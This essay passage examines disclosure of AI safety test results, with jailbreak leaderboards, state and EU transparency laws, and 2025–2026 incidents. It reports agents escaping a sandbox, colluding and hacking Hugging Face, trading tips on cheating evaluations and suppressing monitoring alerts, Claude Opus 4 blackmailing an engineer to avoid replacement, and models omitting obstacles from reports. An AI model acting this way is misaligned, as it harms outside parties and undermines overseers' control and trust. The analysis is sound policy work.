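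FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will try others anyway. By its figures, an attacker with FAR.AI's tools who spent $300 without success on each of the two strongest models before trying Grok would have lost $600 and some time. That would hardly stop anyone seriously planning an attack. Some of the working jailbreaks also used material that FAR.AI says a person could find online in about fifteen minutes.

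This reply is weaker for unskilled attackers. They don't have FAR.AI's tools, may give up after a few refusals, and would save the most effort by starting with the most vulnerable model. Some would also be the easiest to stop. Still, a score would only help them choose a model, not write a jailbreak. The software studies that found more attacks after disclosure looked at the release of details about particular flaws, so they don't settle whether scores have the same effect. Developers could help answer this by counting attempted jailbreaks on their own services. If attempts on Grok and Gemini rose after 29 July 2026 and attempts on Claude and GPT didn't, that would be evidence that the ranking had guided attackers.

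When scores are published may matter as much as what is published. FAR.AI launched its leaderboard about two weeks after testing the models, and MLCommons gives 14 days' notice, while Google Project Zero allows software vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. Two weeks is enough to check a score for mistakes, but perhaps not to rebuild a safeguard. A longer delay would give attackers less to use, but customers would keep using a weak model without knowing it was weak.

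#### Choosing the amount of detail

The Frontier Model Forum's answer is to sort information into three tiers.

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | General methods, models tested, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted researchers, governments and other developers | Full descriptions of threats, detailed methods and analysis |
| 3 | Those who need it to reduce the risk | Specific vulnerabilities, private datasets |

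Details of a specific vulnerability can go to a wider audience after the developer fixes it or after a set time, such as 12 months. Most of what the scoreboards do fits these tiers. MLCommons, FAR.AI and Gray Swan all publish headline scores and keep some or all of their working attacks private. Charnock and colleagues list an even more restrictive option for assessments inside a developer's offices, in which the public learns only that the review took place.

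The Forum is less clear about a weak model already on the market, the case that matters most for a scoreboard. It recommends naming the model if it is publicly available, so that outside experts can help reduce the risk. But it also recommends against publishing the name if the model has a vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risks, so a developer could justify either choice.

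Letting the tier depend on the result can also produce selective reporting. Suppose a developer publishes a detailed report when its model passes a biological test, but only an overall risk level when it fails. Each decision may be sensible on its own. But readers would see the evidence only for passes, and would have to trust the developer about failures, including its judgement of how serious they are. The Forum's reason for asking for more detail about passes is that a claim that a model can't do something dangerous needs outside scrutiny. A developer could avoid most of the bias by deciding before the test which kinds of detail it will publish whatever the result, and by publicly disclosing any exceptions.

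Outsiders would still have to trust that the exception is used properly. Brundage and colleagues argue that public transparency alone can't be enough, because some details are legitimately confidential and others take an expert to interpret. They propose audits by independent experts with secure access to private information, at four levels of assurance ranging from a time-limited review to continuous checks designed to catch deception. An auditor with that access could judge whether publishing a withheld result would help an attacker or only embarrass the developer.

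## What laws and government testing programmes make public

The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose need either a willing developer or a law that gives auditors access. By the end of 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed laws about what large AI developers must disclose, and the US government had a voluntary testing programme. The state laws require developers to publish summaries of some safety test results. The EU law requires developers to run tests and send the full results to a regulator, rather than publish them. The federal programme publishes neither its results nor its terms.

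### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group prepared for the state's governor and which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

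A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law therefore doesn't cover a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to stalk a former partner, however often it works.

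A large developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report by launch day. The report must summarise the risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, their results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A model report that contains this information meets the requirement.

SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests but requires them to comply with their own frameworks. If a framework promises a trial of whether the model helps people grow a virus, the developer breaks the law by skipping it. Promising only "appropriate evaluations" leaves a developer largely free to decide what to test, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the wording vague. Once a developer has named a test, though, it can't drop it quietly, because it must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days.

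The required summary of results also need not contain a score, the number of attempts or most of the other details on the STREAM checklist. If a developer runs ten tests under its framework and describes only the six good results, it may break SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the ban doesn't apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it is hard to predict how much a court would let a summary leave out.

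Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is close to openly refusing to publish it. But a developer that leaves a bad result out of the summary has nothing to redact, so it doesn't have to explain the omission.

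A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries go only to the state and are exempt from public records requests.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks. If they reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law, the employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general. Such an employee could, for example, report a colleague for leaving out a bad result. The attorney general can sue, unlike NASA in its aviation programme, so the California rule probably suits accusations better than admissions of one's own mistakes.

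The state has few other ways to learn what a developer left out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and that those changes became law in March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's wording on thresholds, transparency reports and redactions.

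The differences are small but mostly make the law stricter than California's. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each risk, so a promise of "appropriate evaluations" is less likely to be enough. A developer needs the agreement of a new state office to report on internal models less often than every three months. Repeated violations can cost $3 million each, compared with $1 million in California.

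Illinois went further by requiring audits. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

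Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The auditor's report must explain any material departure from the law's requirements and describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. This last requirement would fill the gap that Staufer and colleagues found in reports by outside evaluators.

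Suppose a developer promises 20 tests in its framework, runs 18, and summarises 15 in its transparency report. Under the California and New York rules, outsiders might never learn about the other five. An Illinois auditor could compare the framework, the internal records and the published summary, much as Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files with the medical journals. But the auditor can do little about a weak framework, because a developer that promises only easy tests and runs them all passes the audit.

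The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions, and the state agencies that enforce the law also get the redacted version, even if they request the report. It is odd to let the developer edit what the enforcers read when the auditor was hired to check the developer's disclosures. The law does exempt unredacted copies held by the agencies from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected that the state might sometimes obtain one.

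### The EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including by trying to make them misbehave. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) fills in the details for companies that choose to sign it. Signatories must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. By the time they put a model on the market, they must send a full model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The office can accept the report up to 15 business days late if the company provides an interim one. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models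 at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The public gets much less, because signatories publish a summary only when it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process.

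In the earlier economic example, which had no regulator, a duty to test without a duty to publish left flaws unrepaired when half the buyers were credulous. But the AI Office reads the full report, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale or fine its maker, so developers could have a strong reason to fix flaws that customers never hear about. Outsiders can't check whether developers fix them, and must rely on the office having enough skilled staff to notice a weak test.

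### The rules compared

| Rule | Tests required | What the public gets | What only government gets | Allowed redactions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Those in the developer's own framework | Framework; summary of risk results at launch | Summaries on internal use; incident reports | Trade secrets, security, public safety; must give reasons | $1 million per violation |
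| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same, with a more detailed framework | Same | Same | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same, with a yearly compliance audit | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Same | Same | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code | Model evaluations, including adversarial tests | A summary, where needed | Full model report; incident reports | Commercial secrets and safeguard details, in the public summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
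| US federal framework | None, as it is voluntary | No publication required | Early access to models; classified cyber results | Nondisclosure terms apply | None |

The smallest developer that counts as large under the state laws has revenue of about $1.4 million a day, more than the $1 million maximum fine for a first violation. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that fine is 0.005% of revenue, while an EU fine could reach $600 million. If the state fines prove effective, it will probably be because the attorney general can charge several violations at once or because a lawsuit embarrasses the company. In the drug trials that DeVito and colleagues studied, the threat of fines didn't get most sponsors to report on time, which gives some reason to doubt that the state fines will work.

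### The federal testing framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also told agencies to set up, by the same deadline, a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Nondisclosure terms apply, and the order rules out any mandatory licence.

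In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cited three unnamed sources who said that only participating companies would see the details of the White House's framework for testing AI models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would also exempt cheaper open models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. By then a coalition from the left and right was asking for its release. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only the big companies had read the rules.

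The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, argues that the main purpose of an evaluation is to give people outside the company a reason to trust its safety claims, and that a hidden evaluation can't do this. Cato says outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators are competent, or whether a model passed because of its maker's political connections. It accepts that the government should withhold details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but it wants those restrictions to be narrow, and the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria to be public.

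The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. Those aims are a good reason to classify the test tasks, which might reveal weaknesses in real systems, but a much weaker reason to hide the framework's general rules. Secrecy also makes the tasks harder to train on. The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about the rules.

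Outsiders don't know which companies take part in the federal programme, so they can't treat a developer's silence as a sign of a bad result. A public list of tested models would help, but according to Dahm and colleagues' theory, a list without results can make it safer for a company to avoid testing altogether. The federal programme could also reduce the information states obtain. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, so a developer that has agreed to keep a federal cyber result secret could argue that it must leave the result out of its California report.

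The government could also publish results without naming the models, as CAICT and UK AISI have sometimes done.

Two later developments affect who does the testing but not what the public sees. In November, the Associated Press reported in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. In December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), officials and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, including the companies' pledge to hire outside auditors.

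### Bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would give officials much more access to test results. The AI policy publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see tests that the companies might not otherwise disclose.

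This access would not by itself make any results public. A regulator could read 200 pages of results, approve the model and publish only the decision. All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in force, so state reports could remain the public's main source for some results.

### Incidents and test results

Incident reporting rules cover different problems from rules on publishing test results, though politicians often discuss the two together. An incident report records something that went wrong outside a deliberate test.

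The California, New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident in almost the same way. The definition covers four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

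Some hypothetical cases show what each rule would miss.

| What happens | Reported as an incident? | In the public summary of results? |
|---|---|---|
| A planned test before launch finds that the model gives expert help with a nerve agent | No | Yes, if the test is part of the framework |
| Three months after launch, staff find a jailbreak that gets the same help, but nobody has used it | No | Not until a new or substantially modified model comes out, and perhaps not then |
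| During ordinary work inside the company, a model tricks its monitors in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk | Yes, in confidence | No |
| Criminals use a jailbroken model to steal $2 million | No | No |

The case that matters most for repairs is a dangerous jailbreak that a developer finds after launch. The state laws put no pressure on the developer comparable to a software disclosure deadline, because the discovery comes too late for the transparency report and too early for an incident report. The EU's code does better because it requires companies to update their model reports, but the updates go to the AI Office rather than the public.

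Unlike NASA's aviation system, the incident rules also exclude most near misses. Under the state laws, a stolen model or a loss of control counts as an incident only if someone has died or been hurt, or if the event fits another part of the definition.

The public sees little of the incident reports. California will publish a yearly report with anonymised totals from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Because there are so few large developers, a report could contain only two or three incidents, and the state may have to remove the details that would explain them. The totals will not replace test results, since a year without incidents may mean only that nobody exploited a flaw the developer already knew about.

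### Evidence of changed behaviour

No published study appears to have measured whether SB 53 changed what developers test or fix. The most detailed study of the law so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Its summary reports no measured change in developers' behaviour. It describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy and advises California on how to carry out the law, for example how detailed frameworks should be and which companies should have to write them. It also calls for California to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

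State laws will probably have only a modest effect, partly because they largely require what developers were already doing. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found that the strictest state bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. For a company that already published a long model report, SB 53 may mainly make it harder to stop publishing one.

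SB 53 should most clearly change when developers publish test results. A large developer now has to publish a summary of its results for a model above the computing threshold by the first day outsiders can use it, with no exception for previews such as the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law does exempt releases that are mainly for evaluation, and a developer might argue that an "experimental" release qualifies, but that would be hard to maintain for a product with millions of users.

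The Future of Life Institute noticed that safety frameworks became fuller as legal deadlines approached, which is some evidence that the laws affected reporting. It is unclear how much of the change came from SB 53, the EU's rules, or the models' growing abilities, which would have given developers more to write about even without the laws. California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the Commission's planned investigations are too recent to show whether enforcement changes anything.

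Comparing developers that SB 53 covers with those it doesn't would help show the law's effect. Suppose that, between 2025 and 2026, the share of models launched with published risk results rose from 60% to 90% in the first group and from 20% to 35% in the second. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law, it raised reporting by about 15 percentage points. But with perhaps half a dozen companies in the first group, one company's change of policy could produce the whole difference. The comparison also wouldn't show whether any developer had run an extra test. Illinois's auditors will be the first outsiders with a legal right to records that could show this, and they don't start until 2028.

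### Small developers and trade secrets

The states included revenue thresholds in their disclosure laws because opponents often argue that big companies can afford the paperwork and start-ups can't. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million threshold to an earlier draft of SB 53 to avoid burdening smaller start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish only basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses. In all three states, the penalties for breaking the reporting rules apply only to large developers.

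This largely deals with the objection, but a model's danger doesn't depend on its maker's revenue. A well-funded start-up could train a very capable model before it has sold much. California's legislature openly accepted this risk, writing that smaller companies' models may need further legislation later. A government institute could cover these companies by running a few standard tests itself, which would spare them most of the cost.

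Developers have reasonable concerns about trade secrets in some documents, such as a detailed account of how they trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, which could help competitors. Test scores rarely pose this risk, because a competitor learns very little about how to build a model from knowing that another one failed 12% of jailbreak attempts. The state laws let developers redact trade secrets but don't specify what information can never qualify, so a developer could try to redact an embarrassing score as commercially sensitive. This would be harder if every redaction note had to name the test. An auditor could then judge whether the secret was real, and the Illinois law already gives auditors the unredacted text.

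### Duties tied to release dates

Most of the duties to publish apply on the day a developer releases a model. Critics worry that this leads to rushed work and misses models that a company uses only internally.

A developer might plan to launch in three weeks when a proper trial of whether its model helps novices with laboratory work would take eight. It could delay the launch or use a multiple-choice test that takes an afternoon. SB 53 allows either option if the developer's framework does. The developer controls the launch date, so the law doesn't force it to hurry. But if a competitor is about to release a similar model, waiting five weeks could cost far more than the trial itself, and whoever writes the summary will be under pressure to finish it.

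Customers choose a model when it comes out, so dropping the launch-day duty would leave them to choose without any results. It might be better to require a short summary at launch and a full report by a fixed date, say 90 days later. The developer would list the unfinished tests in the summary, so readers would know which results to expect in the full report.

The worry about internal models is harder to answer, because the public gets results only when a model is released. If a company finishes training a model in January, uses it from February to write code and run experiments, and releases it in August, the public gets its first summary of results in August. If the company never releases the model, the public gets nothing, even though the model could still escape the company's control or have its weights stolen. These are among the risks the laws were written to address.

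The states do cover internal use, through the summaries developers send to government every three months, so somebody outside the company may learn of a problem before August. But the summaries cover only the developer's own assessments, and officials may keep them confidential forever. A legislature could have them published after a year, with security details removed. Most of the models would be out of date by then, so rivals and attackers would gain little. Researchers could compare what developers told the state with what they told the public.

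## Cases from 2025 and 2026: what followed when bad results became public

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that as long as reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. If so, companies that disclose their results could also test less, because they can't be embarrassed by a bad result they never obtained. Five recent cases, four at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, give a first idea of whether this happens.

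### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI had some warning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI discovered in early July that its agents were leaving each other messages. It tried to stop them, but they found another way to communicate, and the break-in followed within days. OpenAI (2026) says its security team discovered the activity. But ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites sources who told Reuters that OpenAI did not know what had happened until after the attack was contained. OpenAI's account doesn't say when its team made the discovery, so both versions could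 be true.

The victim, Hugging Face, went public first, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent had accessed some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had fixed the flaws that let the agent in and told the police, but it didn't know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible on 21 July. A week later it added that the models had also got into a few accounts at other services, and that it had deactivated the research prototype involved.

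METR's August review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI had written in July that they were trying to get the test's solutions.

Officials responded quickly. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general announced a joint demand to OpenAI from 15 states (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, Iowa Attorney General, 2026), and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). In between, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in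 an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to both the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, so the slowdown might have happened without the break-in.

The first repairs weren't enough, and OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by 18 November its frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could halt a job's model output within 35 seconds.

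California's attorney general had sued OpenAI two days earlier. The state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly starting that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

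### The incident OpenAI kept quiet about

OpenAI agents had also taken over a little-used German wiki in the spring, and OpenAI did not disclose this publicly until outsiders had. Reuters reported the episode on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), citing new research and two people familiar with the matter. The agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, and shared tips on cheating in evaluations.

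Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reported that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026) reported that unnamed employees said executives had pressured them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI excluded the wiki from what two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, could investigate.

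OpenAI said it had treated the break-in as a security incident, which has established disclosure rules, and the wiki as a research finding about misbehaving models, which doesn't. The Next Web considers the distinction real because the break-in had security consequences for a third party. OpenAI also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour. That is partly right, since the EU code sets reporting deadlines but the wiki incident doesn't clearly fit any of its categories.

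The chance of being found out may also have mattered. Suppose a company loses 100 if it reports an incident itself, 150 if somebody else reveals that it hid the incident, and nothing if the incident stays hidden. On average, it then loses less by staying silent if the chance of exposure is below two-thirds. Exposure was very likely after Hugging Face had published its notice and gone to the police, but it must have seemed much less likely for a dormant wiki. Two incidents can't establish that OpenAI reasoned this way, but they fit the theory that companies disclose what they expect others to find.

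On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and promised to publish future ones within six business days if they are straightforward and within 12 if they need a minor investigation (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). More complex cases, including those that involve other companies, can take longer. OpenAI decides which category each case falls into, although employees can appeal to senior leaders if they disagree with a decision not to disclose.

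Exposure changed OpenAI's reporting, at least for a while. The wiki story made the company look secretive, and within two weeks it disclosed incidents that outsiders apparently hadn't found.

### A release stopped by private tests

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

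Private testing had a larger effect here than most published scores do. In the earlier economic example, a developer with trusting customers would have hidden the flaw and sold the model anyway. OpenAI instead gave up a planned launch because of results its customers hadn't seen.

But OpenAI was already under public scrutiny by then. The decision became public ten weeks after the company admitted to the Hugging Face break-in, when state officials were already demanding answers. OpenAI says its stricter requirements have slowed its releases. The model might have passed under the standards of early July, or its results might have been bad enough to stop a launch at any time.

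OpenAI's decision to halt a rollout is known only because it reached the press. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected experts' comments on it. State laws don't require a public report on a model that is never released, so other developers may have shelved models without anyone noticing.

### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a long model report. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails said the replacement shared Claude's values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic explained it had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options.

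The BBC's headline the next day was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", which left out that the company was fictional. A month later, the Anthropic-led study *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

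Claude had therefore made headlines for something that rival models also did, because Anthropic had run the test and published the result. This is the best evidence in the five cases that candour hurts a developer, though the harm seems to have been small. Customers clearly didn't leave in large numbers. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that its annualised revenue had grown from about $1 billion at the start of the year to more than $5 billion in August, although it might have grown even faster without the headlines.

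Anthropic also kept publishing such results. In September 2025, it reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better but sometimes said it suspected it was being tested, which makes the improvement harder to trust. In November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 had used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. It also reported that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models.

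Anthropic's experience may not apply to other developers, because the company markets itself partly on safety research. A frightening result can support its argument that AI is dangerous and needs careful developers. The same headlines might have harmed a company that markets itself on convenience much more.

### A bad result published with a partial fix

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user might then believe that a report drew on a spreadsheet the model could not open.

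OpenAI wrote that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. It announced the fix together with the problem, so public reaction can't have prompted the fix, though OpenAI may have prepared it because it expected to publish the result. The fix applies only to Codex. A business that builds its own agent on the same model would presumably have to write and test similar instructions, and it would know to do so only because OpenAI published the result.

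The disclosure has not visibly harmed OpenAI so far. The flaw was modest, nobody had been hurt, and most of the other results were neutral or good. Developers probably find bad results like this one the easiest to publish.

### Punished for what happened or for reporting it

The claim that candour is punished is about penalties a company faces only because it chose to publish. Most of the penalties in these cases look like they were for the event itself and would have followed no matter who revealed it.

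| Cost to the developer | Would it have arisen if somebody else had revealed the facts? |
|---|---|
| California's claim that OpenAI lacked safeguards | Yes |
| California's claim that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive | Probably, but with less evidence |
| Criticism over the German wiki | Yes, and OpenAI's silence made it worse |
| Missed launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, because the test result caused it and not the publicity |
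| Headlines about blackmail by Claude | Yes, but nobody else might have run the test |

The attack set off the California case. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general began investigating after the attack and considers it "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) also says the suit is about missing safeguards. Hugging Face had already told the police, so OpenAI could hardly have avoided an investigation by staying silent. The suit also complains about OpenAI's "lack of transparency", so it partly penalises OpenAI for withholding information.

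But the suit also uses OpenAI's disclosures against it. Boone reported that the attorney general cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and research it published a month later on how more capable models are harder to supervise. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI also admitted that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. A company lawyer who reads the complaint could reasonably advise publishing less in future.

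Liability for the break-in may also discourage testing, whether or not anyone punishes candour, because the break-in happened during a test. A developer that never measured its models' hacking ability would have avoided that accident. Developers facing such liability could make their tests safer, as OpenAI says it has done, or run fewer of them. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the scope of EU law. If they are right, the exemption protects testing but also covers the activity that caused the damage.

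None of the five cases shows a developer giving up a kind of test because of bad publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic both continued to publish unflattering results through November 2026. OpenAI's pauses interrupted some evaluations, but it paused because its models had got out.

### Results that leave no case

These cases are a poor sample of bad results, because a result that nobody reports never becomes a case. Suppose developers get 20 bad results in a year and publish the four they expect to cause the least trouble, and outsiders expose two more. Anyone studying those six cases would find that voluntary disclosure did little harm and that concealment ended in scandal, but the 14 results that stayed hidden might show that concealment usually works.

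OpenAI had such a pool of unreported results until recently. In September 2026 it disclosed six incidents, the earliest of which had happened in October 2025 and stayed out of public view for about 11 months. A test that someone cancels for fear of the result is even harder to find. The evidence, if there is any, would be a gap in the developer's internal plans. For example, after a lawsuit, a company might drop an evaluation from its schedule that it had run on every previous model.

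The order of events doesn't establish what caused them. OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face break-in became public, but the break-in would have alarmed its engineers even if nobody outside had heard of it. The rapid growth in its models' abilities may also have prompted the change. To isolate the effect of publicity, we would need a similar incident that stayed private and a record of what the company fixed afterwards. The closest case is the German wiki where OpenAI's agents were trading messages in the spring. By July, OpenAI agents were again trading messages, this time inside the company's own systems. Mowshowitz argues from technical traces that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the break-in. If so, private knowledge didn't lead to an adequate repair, but Reuters established only that officials knew some weeks before September.

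### Legal protection for disclosed results

Developers would risk less by publishing safety test results if courts and regulators couldn't use those results against them. American courts already apply a somewhat similar rule to repairs. A plaintiff generally can't use a company's repairs after an accident to prove that it had been negligent, because the rule's drafters didn't want to discourage repairs.

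The case for protecting developers that disclose flaws is that penalizing them for knowing about a flaw can discourage testing. Suppose that a flaw does an average of 50 worth of harm, that courts make the developer pay for it, and that they double the payment if the developer knew about the flaw and left it in place. If a repair costs 20, testing is worthwhile because the developer pays 20 instead of 50. If a repair costs 80, a developer that tests will pay 80 to avoid paying 100, while one that doesn't test pays only 50. If developers that disclosed a flaw were exempt from the doubling, testing would no longer carry this penalty, and the public would learn about the flaw.

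Full immunity would go too far. A developer that owed nothing for disclosed flaws would publish a flaw and leave it unfixed even when the repair cost only 20. People harmed by the flaw would lose their claim because of a paragraph in a model report they had probably never read. A company could also deceive people by advertising a model as safe, publishing the contrary result deep in a long document, and then arguing that no court may compare the two.

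The five cases also give some reason to doubt that protection is needed, since both companies kept disclosing without it. But both are large and closely watched, and have good lawyers. The people most likely to be deterred from disclosing are those whose results we haven't seen.

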